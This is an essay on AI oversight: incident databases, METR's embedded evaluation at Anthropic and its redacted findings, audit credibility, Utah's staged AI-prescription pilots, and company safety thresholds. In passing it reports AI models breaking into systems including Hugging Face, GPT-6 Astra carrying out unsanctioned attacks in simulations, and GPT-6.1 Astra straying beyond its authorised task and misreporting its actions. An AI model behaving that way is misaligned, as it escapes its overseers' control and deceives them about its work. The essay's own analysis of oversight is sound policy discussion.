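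Public databases offer a partial record of AI failures. The AI Incident Database collects accounts of harm and near harm, mostly from the press, and the OECD, an organisation of mainly rich countries, runs a monitor that finds incidents in news stories. These records can help developers learn how similar systems have failed, but they can't show how often failures happen, because the press is more likely to report a dramatic chatbot failure than an error that a hospital quietly corrects.

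More reporting could also feed alarm. When a new reporting duty starts, the number of known incidents will rise, as it did in Denmark, even if AI systems are getting safer. California is due to publish anonymous summaries from 2027, and a newspaper could easily present the second year's higher count as a growing danger. Regulators could reduce this risk by publishing how much AI systems are used alongside the number of incidents, and by separating near misses from harm. They would first have to agree on a unit for measuring the use of AI agents.

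Outside transport, AI has nothing quite like the US National Transportation Safety Board. Anthropic, for example, wrote the main account of its own models' break-ins. Its engineers had the best access to the evidence, but they had a stake in the findings.

### Evaluators with desks inside the company

Outside evaluators could give an independent account before anything goes wrong. OpenAI has supported independent tests of early model versions since GPT-4. Such tests show what a model can do, but not how a company trains it or uses it internally.

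In October 2026, Anthropic announced in *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) that a team from METR, a nonprofit evaluator, had begun receiving "employee-like access". Anthropic said it could not publish everything relevant to safety because some of it would help malicious actors or competitors, so it would let outsiders see the evidence and report their conclusions. EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026) reports that Anthropic gave the six METR employees equipment and workspace.

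*Anthropic дозволяє незалежним дослідникам зазирнути «під капот» з доступом на рівні співробітників* (Сизов, 2026), a Ukrainian article, gives more of the terms of METR's access to Anthropic. METR's team has roughly the same internal tools as Anthropic's own risk teams, and Anthropic encourages its employees to speak to the team as they would to colleagues. Anthropic can't veto publication, but it can require METR to remove information in narrow categories set in advance, such as customer data, legally privileged material and details of model architecture. METR may say publicly whether it thinks a removal was justified.

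In November 2026, OpenAI announced agreements with the assessors METR, Apollo Research, Transluce and Goodfire in *Our first phase of embedded assessments*. Each assessor works within an agreed scope and publishes independently, but OpenAI can remove confidential information and ask them to delay publication.

Anthropic compares its arrangement to the examiners whom regulators station inside large banks. Bank examiners have legal authority, and a bank can't remove them. But they keep most of their findings confidential, whereas METR publishes. Legal authority also doesn't guarantee results. When Silicon Valley Bank failed in 2023, its Federal Reserve supervisors had 31 open warnings about it and had not made it fix the problems in time.

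Gyges (2026) argues in *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?* that METR is not a meaningful check, because it has too few staff, too many ties to the company and no authority that Anthropic can't revoke. METR has disclosed that some of its staff have strong social ties to employees of AI companies, and that it works in a shared research centre that hosts some of those employees. Gyges thinks an accountant in the same position might have to withdraw from an audit.

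Anthropic can revoke outsiders' access, and it also chooses which outsiders to admit. *Anthropic skirts UK safety review amid rising AI transparency concerns* (Ruberry, 2026) reported in September that the company had declined to submit its latest model to a British safety institute for testing. Access that a company can withdraw still produces information while it lasts, and ending it would look bad if METR were free to say why. But such access is least dependable when the company has the most to hide.

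### METR's findings as a test of independence

In its risk reports, Anthropic argues that its models are acceptably safe. METR's reviews of these reports give some idea of how independent the evaluator is in practice. In May, METR (2026) examined Anthropic's argument that its models were very unlikely to cause a catastrophe by automating research. METR agreed with the conclusion but judged that the evidence did not establish it. Among other problems, Anthropic had relied on a small staff survey and had counted one missing answer as a negative answer.

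The next disagreement was over how much AI was speeding up Anthropic's own research. In August the company said publicly that the speed-up was significant "but not yet by a factor of 2". *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) reports that the private version gave a central estimate just below two, and that Anthropic thought this more likely too high than too low but called a figure above two plausible. METR calculated 1.97 from one of the private indicators and suggested that "roughly two" would have been more informative.

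The difference between 1.97 and 2 matters because Anthropic's safety policy uses a doubling as a threshold. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agreed that the models of mid-July posed a low risk of catastrophe, but found it plausible that they had already crossed the company's early warning threshold. Only someone with access to the private version of the report could have discovered that the public one understated the acceleration, and METR's decision to publish that criticism is real evidence of its independence.

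This would be stronger evidence if the finding had been more unwelcome to Anthropic. Dario Amodei, its chief executive, had already warned in September that AI was increasingly building its successors, and investors may want to put money into a company that improves its products twice as fast. A finding that Anthropic's safeguards had failed, or that its managers had ignored a warning, would be a harder test.

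METR's separate *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) shows how much control Anthropic kept over what METR could publish. Anthropic could redact any non-public information, not only the narrow categories in its October announcement, and it removed most of the evidence that METR found most informative. Anthropic said the removals protected information that could speed up other developers. METR could disclose that evidence had been removed and list which important evidence it could not discuss.

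On 4 December 2026 Anthropic refused to give the unredacted report to the Commons business committee. In *METR's Report on Artificial Intelligence Research and Development at Anthropic*, White (2026) accepted on the company's behalf that the redactions make METR's work hard for others to verify. Byrne (2026), the committee's chair, replied the same day under the same title and asked for a confidential copy within a week. Byrne's argument is good, because Anthropic can keep secrets from competitors while letting a committee read them in private. An investigator with the NTSB's powers could have required the company to hand over the report.

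### Bad news is easier to believe than good news

A company's control over what an evaluator publishes matters much more when the evaluator reports no problems. The company has little reason to allow false criticism of itself, so critical findings are credible even from an evaluator it can influence. A favourable report could mean that the evaluator found nothing wrong, or that the company kept a finding out.

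Suppose there is a 20% chance that a system has a serious fault, and an evaluator would find such a fault 70% of the time and never reports one that isn't there. If the evaluator publishes everything, a clean report lowers the chance of a fault to

0.2 × 0.3 / (0.2 × 0.3 + 0.8) ≈ 7%

Now suppose the company keeps half of the bad findings out of the report. A faulty system then gets a clean report 65% of the time, and the chance of a fault after a clean report is

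0.2 × 0.65 / (0.2 × 0.65 + 0.8) ≈ 14%

A customer who doesn't know about the interference will think the system is twice as safe as it is. The customer may then check it less, so assurance can lead to overreliance.

Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026), in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, state that Anthropic's older terms would have let it veto their review or redact any part of it. Anthropic made no redactions, and METR did not change its conclusions. But readers can't learn much about interference from a published review that the company left alone, because a vetoed one might never have become public. Anthropic therefore made an important concession when it gave up the veto.

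### A credible report can also raise alarm

METR's assessment did not calm readers. Mowshowitz (2026) says in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* that it led many of them to expect very powerful AI sooner, and adds that anyone who had to change their mind a lot had been wrong before. Cotra (2026), who works at METR but not on this project, writes in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now* that she concluded from the public report that Anthropic had probably already crossed its threshold for dramatic acceleration.

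Some of this change may have been justified. If AI research is speeding up, people who had assumed otherwise ought to worry more. But the headline left out much of the uncertainty. Scripps News' *Anthropic is reportedly rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls* (2026) summarised the finding as development "around twice as quickly as it was a year ago", but METR's estimate was for well-specified tasks with clear measures of success. *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (Lorica, 2026) reports that the estimate ranged from 1.1 to 2.9 times the earlier pace, depending on how METR analysed the benchmarks, and fell to 1.4 when METR included other companies' models.

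Those figures are compatible with either a modest or a dramatic acceleration. The redactions make it harder for outsiders to narrow the range, so they have to decide how far to trust METR's judgement. A second team with the same access could help. According to EconoTimes, Irene Solaiman, who leads policy at Hugging Face, told TechCrunch that evaluators' expertise and repeatable tests matter as well as access.

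### Do audits make trust more accurate or only higher?

Few experiments have tested how audits affect trust in AI. In *Certification Labels for Trustworthy AI* (2023), Nicolas Scharowski and colleagues surveyed 302 people in Switzerland and found that a certification label raised trust in AI systems and willingness to use them. The study did not test whether the label helped people tell good systems from bad ones.

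To measure calibration, researchers would have to let people work with good and bad systems, with and without an audit. Suppose people follow 60% of the advice from each system without an audit. If an audit raises this to 80% for the good system and lowers it to 30% for the bad one, it has improved calibration. If it raises both to 80%, it has only increased trust, and people using the bad system are worse off. News that a government has begun to regulate AI could also raise trust in both, because people hear the same news whichever system they use.

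The best experiment on what makes an audit accurate took place in Gujarat, India. Industrial plants there chose and paid the auditors who measured their pollution, and the auditors routinely reported readings just below the legal limit when the true figures were higher. Esther Duflo, Michael Greenstone and two colleagues changed this for a randomly chosen group of plants by assigning the auditors at random, paying them a fixed fee from a central fund, and having other engineers repeat some of the measurements. Auditors in this group were 80% less likely to report falsely that a plant met the standard, and the plants then reduced their pollution.

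METR already meets part of this standard. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) reports that METR took no payment from Anthropic for the assessment and used free tokens (credit for running the company's models) mostly for data analysis. But Anthropic chose METR, could decline its individual requests for information, and has not let anyone repeat its measurements. The auditors promised under the White House accord may be in a weaker position, because each company will hire its own. If the government wanted the public to rely on their reports, it could assign auditors to companies, pay them from a shared fund and send a second team to recheck a few results.

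## Whether rules fixed in advance steady decisions

Audits supply evidence about an AI system, but the people in charge still have to decide how to act on it, often just after a failure or just before a product launch. They can help steady that decision by making part of it earlier, at a calm moment, and writing down what evidence would lead them to loosen or tighten their control of the system. Later they mainly have to check whether they have that evidence.

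The economists Finn Kydland and Edward Prescott argued for binding rules in 1977. In one of their examples, a government doesn't want people to build houses on a flood plain, so it announces that it won't pay for flood defences there. Once the houses exist, defending them becomes the sensible choice. Builders foresee this and ignore the announcement. An AI company may likewise plan never to release a model that fails its safety tests, then find the plan much less attractive when it has spent heavily on the model and customers are waiting.

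### Utah's acne prescriptions

In October 2026, Utah began a one-year pilot in which an AI system made by Nolla Health issues new acne prescriptions to adults who have not visited a doctor. It can choose only from approved topical treatments and does not handle severe acne.

Doctors approve every prescription for the first 100 patients before it goes out. For the next 400 patients, the system prescribes directly and a doctor reviews each case afterwards. After that, doctors check only a sample. *Utah Pilot Tests AI-Issued Initial Prescriptions* (ASCO AI in Oncology, 2026) describes a weekly sample, while *Utah medical company announces 'AI-powered prescriptions'* (Lund, 2026) describes a monthly sample of 10% of prescriptions, plus every case that involves a side effect. To move to the next stage, the company needs 95% agreement with the doctors, no serious adverse events and written approval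 from the state.

A clean record of 100 patients proves less than it may seem to. If the true rate of serious errors is p, the chance of seeing none in n independent cases is (1 − p)^n. The highest rate that would still produce a clean record 5% of the time is the upper 95% bound:

(1 − p)^n = 0.05, so p ≈ 3/n

The bound is about 3% after 100 patients and about 0.6% after 500. The table shows how often systems with different error rates would make no serious errors.

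| True rate of serious errors | Chance of a clean record, 100 patients | Chance of a clean record, 500 patients |
|---|---|---|
| 3 in 100 | 5% | Almost 0 |
| 1 in 100 | 37% | 1% |
| 1 in 1,000 | 90% | 61% |
| 1 in 10,000 | 99% | 95% |

A system that made a serious error with one patient in 1,000 would therefore probably pass. That standard may be good enough for skin creams, which rarely do serious harm. For a drug that can kill, a state might want to rule out error rates above 1 in 10,000, which would take about 30,000 cases without a serious error.

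The bounds also hold only if later patients, and the later system, resemble the earlier ones. If one patient in ten has dark skin, on which acne can look different, a sample of 500 includes about 50 such patients, and finding no errors among them rules out only error rates above about 6%. If the company replaces its model after 300 patients, only the last 200 cases test the new one.

In the first stage, doctors can stop a bad prescription, so an absence of harm is partly a result of their checks. How often they agree with the AI is better evidence of its quality. Nolla told ASCO AI in Oncology that clinicians had agreed with more than 96% of its recommendations. A system with a true agreement rate of 96% would miss the 95% target in about a fifth of 100-patient trials, and one with a true rate of 90% would reach it in about 6%. The target separates good systems from mediocre ones fairly well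 if the doctors judge independently. They may not, because they see the AI's answer before giving their own. One of the doctors overseeing the pilot is also Nolla's chief medical adviser.

The Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Agreement Between the Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy* (2026) with Nolla allows either side to propose changes to the plan, which take effect if everyone signs. Nolla therefore can't change the stages alone, but it can with the state's agreement. The agreement also bars Nolla from disclaiming liability for harm, which gives it a financial reason to be careful after the doctors' checks become less frequent.

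### When the medical board objected

An earlier Utah pilot, in which another company, Doctronic, runs an AI system that renews existing prescriptions, has already come under pressure. According to Dinsmore's *The Chatbot Will See You Now*, a doctor must verify the first 250 renewals in each class of drug before the system can renew prescriptions in that class by itself. Counting each class separately is sensible, because a good record with blood pressure pills is weak evidence of how the system will handle antidepressants.

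In April 2026, 11 of the 14 members of the state's medical board signed a letter complaining that nobody had consulted the board about the pilot and urging the state to suspend it immediately (Utah Medical Licensing Board, 2026). The state refused the next day, saying that a doctor was still reviewing every renewal (Utah Department of Commerce, *DOPL and OAIP Response to Board Concerns*, 2026).

The stages probably made that refusal easier. Without them, officials would have had to choose between overruling most of the medical board on a question of safety and halting a pilot with no known victims. Instead, officials could point to a protection already in place that would stay until the data justified removing it.

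The episode doesn't show whether Utah would hold back a company that had disappointing results and was impatient to expand. Doctronic was still in its first phase after five months, so the state was at least not rushing. But the early results came from Doctronic's own physicians, according to Fierce Healthcare's *Inside Doctronic’s AI prescription refill pilot program in Utah*, though the state has started an independent review. The Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Doctronic AI Regulatory Mitigation Agreement* shows that the state and the company had also agreed to change which data to collect, putting safety measures first and leaving most measures of benefit for later. This was reasonable, but a series of small, friendly adjustments could weaken a rule without anyone deciding to do so.

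### OpenAI's two decisions about Astra

AI companies have written similar rules for themselves. OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* sets two capability thresholds. A model that reaches "High" needs adequate safeguards before release, and one that reaches "Critical" also needs them during development. An internal safety group makes recommendations, and the company's leaders make the final decision.

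On 7 August 2026, OpenAI announced in *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026) that it could not rule out Critical hacking ability in Astra, a model it was developing. It paused some training. On 1 September it concluded that Astra had crossed the Critical threshold, and two days later it released the model as GPT-6 Astra, with what its *Safety overview* (2026) describes as significantly stronger protections. Fried's *OpenAI to limit access to Astra's most powerful cyber capabilities* (2026) reports that only a limited group of testers would get the model's full power.

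The release, 27 days after the first warning, was consistent with the framework, which requires safeguards but does not forbid release. It is harder to know whether the safeguards were sufficient, because OpenAI set the threshold, ran the tests and judged the protections. Later that month, Britain's AI Security Institute found that GPT-6 Astra carried out unsanctioned attacks in simulations more often than OpenAI's earlier models, according to Jackson's *Scrapping Astra 6.1 looks like a good call* (2026).

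OpenAI then shelved the next version, GPT-6.1 Astra, which it had planned to release in October. Kanchwala (2026) reports in *'More Deceptive Than Predecessor': OpenAI Scraps GPT-6.1 Astra Launch Over Safety Concerns* that the model did worse than its predecessor on two tests, which measured whether it stayed within its authorised task and whether it reported what it had done. The decision hurt the company, as it came just before its annual event for developers, and Jackson notes that some users promised to switch to Anthropic.

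The cancellation is good evidence that a company can keep to a safety standard when doing so costs it money. It is weaker evidence that thresholds fixed in advance steady decisions. The framework's thresholds concern what a model can do, whereas GPT-6.1 Astra fell short in how it behaved. OpenAI said the model "didn't quite meet the bar" (Ray, 2026, *OpenAI Shelves Newest AI Model After It 'Didn’t Quite Meet the Bar'*), but outsiders can't tell how much of that bar was set before the results came in. They are also more likely to hear about a cancelled release than about a model that passed because someone relaxed a test.

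Jackson thinks OpenAI made the right decision but should not have been the one to make it, since any company has strong financial reasons to release its best model. This objection applies no matter how well OpenAI behaves, because its standards do not bind its competitors.

### Anthropic's threshold

Anthropic's safety policy includes a threshold for AI-accelerated progress, which is met if the company observes the speed-up or expects it. On 10 November 2026, in an amended filing for its stock market listing, Anthropic said it had met the threshold. It based this "on what we expect from future models and our overall rate of progress", not on what it had observed from its current models.

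A threshold that can apply to expected progress is useful because a company that waits for proof may add safeguards too late. But it also leaves the company largely to judge when the threshold applies. Anthropic's announcement came five days after METR published its assessment of the speed-up. We can't tell from the dates whether Anthropic would have announced this as soon without an outside evaluator, or without the legal duties that come with selling shares.

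### Changing the rule once it matters

On 18 August, 11 days after the first warning about Astra, OpenAI announced that it was rewriting its framework. Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026) notes that most of the framework dated from 2023 and that models were now approaching or reaching its thresholds, so the timing of the rewrite invites suspicion.

However, the changes announced that day tightened control. The main one, according to *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach* (Constantin, 2026), is a monitoring system meant to raise an alarm within 30 minutes of worrying activity. It adds about 20% to the computing power a model needs, and OpenAI made it compulsory for its most capable training runs. The company had not been monitoring the model that broke into Hugging Face because it had underestimated what the model could do. OpenAI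 could not have corrected that mistake under a framework it could never revise.

Other revisions have loosened commitments. In April 2025 OpenAI added a clause that lets it adjust its requirements if a rival releases a high-risk system without comparable safeguards. In 2023 Anthropic pledged to stop training more capable models if it lacked adequate safeguards for them. Time magazine reported in February 2026 that Anthropic had dropped this pledge, partly because its leaders doubted that stopping would help while competitors continued.

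Companies may be right to let a pledge to pause lapse when competitors press ahead, since a pause by one careful company could hand the lead to a careless one. But the main purpose of such a pledge is to resist competitive pressure, and a pledge with this exception does little to resist it. A company could make revisions to its rules more credible by judging its current model under both the old rule and the new one and publishing both results. Outsiders would then see whether the revision let through a model that the old rule would have stopped.

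### A presumption that helped convict innocent people

A rule that nobody revises can do great harm. English courts presume that a computer was working correctly unless someone produces evidence that it wasn't. Until 2000, a statute required prosecutors who relied on computer records to show that the computer had been working properly. The Law Commission, which advises on legal reform, considered this requirement burdensome and of little use, and Parliament passed the repeal in 1999.

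That same year the Post Office began installing Horizon, accounting software supplied by Fujitsu, in its branches. When Horizon showed a shortfall, the Post Office often accused the person who ran the branch of theft or false accounting. Courts convicted more than 900 people in cases that involved Horizon data.

The presumption put the burden on the people least able to meet it. A subpostmaster who suspected a fault needed technical records that only the Post Office and Fujitsu had. It took a lawsuit by more than 500 subpostmasters to make the evidence public, and in 2019 a High Court judge ruled that bugs in Horizon could cause false shortfalls. In 2024 Parliament passed a law that quashed most of the remaining convictions at once.

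Most computers work properly most of the time, but this does little to justify the presumption in prosecutions, because prosecutors choose the unusual cases. Suppose 10,000 branches use the software, 50 managers steal in a given year, and bugs create false shortfalls at 50 other branches. The software is correct for 99.5% of the branches, yet half of the accusations are false.

The rule was not the only cause of the convictions. The Post Office also failed to disclose faults it knew about, and many defendants pleaded guilty to a lesser charge to avoid prison. But the rule had no provision for reviewing it as complaints accumulated, and people could take each conviction as further evidence that Horizon was sound. In January 2025 the government asked for views on changing the rule. By contrast, the American drug law of 1938 put the burden of proof on the manufacturer, which was best placed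 to produce the evidence.

### Laws that expire

An expiry date forces lawmakers to look at a rule again, and Romano recommends one for laws passed in a financial crisis. The record elsewhere is mixed. Starting in 1976, about three dozen American states adopted "sunset" laws, under which agencies would close unless legislators renewed them. Roughly a dozen states later repealed or suspended these laws because the reviews took a lot of work and closed few important agencies.

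The Patriot Act shows how expiry dates fail and how they can help. Congress passed it six weeks after the attacks of 11 September 2001 and set 16 of its surveillance powers to expire at the end of 2005. After a short extension, Congress made 14 of them permanent. In 2013 Edward Snowden, a government contractor, revealed that the National Security Agency was using one of the two remaining powers to collect records of most Americans' telephone calls. That power expired on 1 June 2015, and the next day Congress passed a law that ended the bulk collection. The deadline gave critics of the collection leverage, but they also needed Snowden's evidence.

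The effect of an expiry date depends on what happens if nobody acts. Utah's permission for Nolla ends after a year unless the state extends it, so the company has to make the case for continuing. If a safety requirement has an expiry date, the industry can end it just by blocking its renewal, possibly at a time when the public has lost interest. A duty to review avoids this problem because the rule stays in force in the meantime. The EU's AI Act requires the Commission to consider every year whether to change its lists of banned practices and high-risk uses. There is no evidence yet that these reviews make the lists more accurate.

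### Experts at a distance from politics

How steady a review is depends on the people who carry it out. In *Breaking the Vicious Circle* (1993), Stephen Breyer, then a federal judge and later a Supreme Court justice, argued that public alarm, hasty laws and uncertain science reinforce one another, so governments spend huge sums on tiny risks and neglect larger ones. He proposed a small, prestigious group of civil servants with experience in several agencies, who would compare risks across government and move resources to where they would save the most lives.

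Kuran and Sunstein adopted the idea of fixing rules in advance as a defence against availability cascades. They also wanted a committee in Congress to compare risks, a public source of reliable risk information, and wider use of cost-benefit analysis.

The United States never created Breyer's group, so nobody has tested it. The nearest evidence comes from central banks, which many governments have made independent so that politicians can't cut interest rates before an election. Alberto Alesina and Lawrence Summers reported in 1993 that, among 16 rich countries, those with more independent central banks had lower inflation and about the same economic growth. Independence may not have caused the lower inflation, because a public that hates inflation may both insist on an independent bank and punish politicians who let prices rise. An AI agency's results would also be harder to judge than a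 central bank's, because statisticians publish the inflation rate every month but nobody can measure how much an agency has reduced the risk of a catastrophe.

Cost-benefit review has a longer record. American presidents have required it for major regulations since 1981. It does not always favour industry. In 1985 the Environmental Protection Agency used it to justify cutting the lead allowed in leaded petrol by about 90%. But Robert Hahn and Paul Tetlock, who reviewed the research in 2008, found little evidence that economic analysis had substantially improved regulatory decisions overall. Cost-benefit review could work well for an AI diagnostic tool, because officials can compare its errors with doctors'. But for the most powerful AI systems, the result depends mainly on a disputed guess about the chance of disaster, so two honest analysts could recommend opposite policies.

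### The case against insulation

An agency independent enough to disregard a public panic can also ignore voters. This matters because many decisions about AI involve values as well as facts, and experts in machine learning have no special authority on values.

Defenders of independent agencies reply that legislators can choose the goals and leave only the means to experts. In *Unelected Power* (2018), Paul Tucker, a former deputy governor of the Bank of England, argues that legislators should delegate power to an insulated agency only if society has settled on a clear goal and outsiders can monitor whether the agency is meeting it. By this standard, an independent body could reasonably test whether a model can escape from a closed environment, because the goal is clear and others can repeat the test. Letting the same body decide whether anyone may build superintelligence would be much harder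 to justify.

Distance from voters also doesn't keep the industry away, and may mean that officials hear from it more than from anyone else. Economists call a regulator "captured" when it comes to serve the industry it oversees. Before the Fukushima accident, Japan's nuclear safety agency sat inside the ministry that promoted nuclear power. A parliamentary commission concluded in 2012 that the operators had captured their regulators, who let them postpone safety measures. The hope of a job in the industry can have a similar effect. Haris Tabakovic and Thomas Wollmann found that American patent examiners granted more patents to firms that later hired them.

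An AI agency would be especially exposed to industry influence, because most people who understand the newest models work for the companies that build them or used to. Longer waiting periods before officials may join the industry would help, though they might deter good applicants. Publishing test results would also help, because outside researchers could then challenge a suspiciously lenient decision. Neither measure would fully solve the problem, but leaving decisions to elected politicians would not avoid it, because companies lobby them too.

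### Citizens' panels

Citizens' assemblies and deliberative polls are meant to produce steadier public judgements than ordinary polls do. Organisers choose people roughly at random, give them balanced information, let them question experts and discuss the subject in small groups, and then ask for their views.

South Korea used this method on nuclear power. In 2017 a new president who wanted to phase it out halted work on two partly built reactors and let a panel of 471 citizens decide whether to finish them. At the start, 37% of those surveyed wanted to resume construction, 28% wanted to stop and 36% were undecided. After a month of study and a weekend of discussion, about 60% of the panel chose to resume. Most also wanted the country to rely less on nuclear power. The government accepted both conclusions, so the panel reversed a sudden restriction without giving the industry everything it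 wanted.

Governments do not always adopt what citizens' panels propose. President Macron promised in 2019 to pass on the proposals of a French citizens' convention on climate "without filter", then rejected or weakened many of them. The Korean result also comes from a single panel with no comparison group, and people who had studied different material might have decided differently.

Panels on AI have so far had little power. In 2023 Meta and Stanford University brought together about 1,500 people from Brazil, Germany, Spain and the United States to discuss how chatbots should behave. Such events show that ordinary people can discuss AI in some detail, but there is no evidence that one has kept a government from overreacting to an AI failure or from relaxing too soon. A government could learn more by holding similar panels and ordinary polls before and after a well-publicised failure. If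 the poll results changed sharply and the panels' views barely changed, the panels would be a better guide to what people want once they have had time to think.
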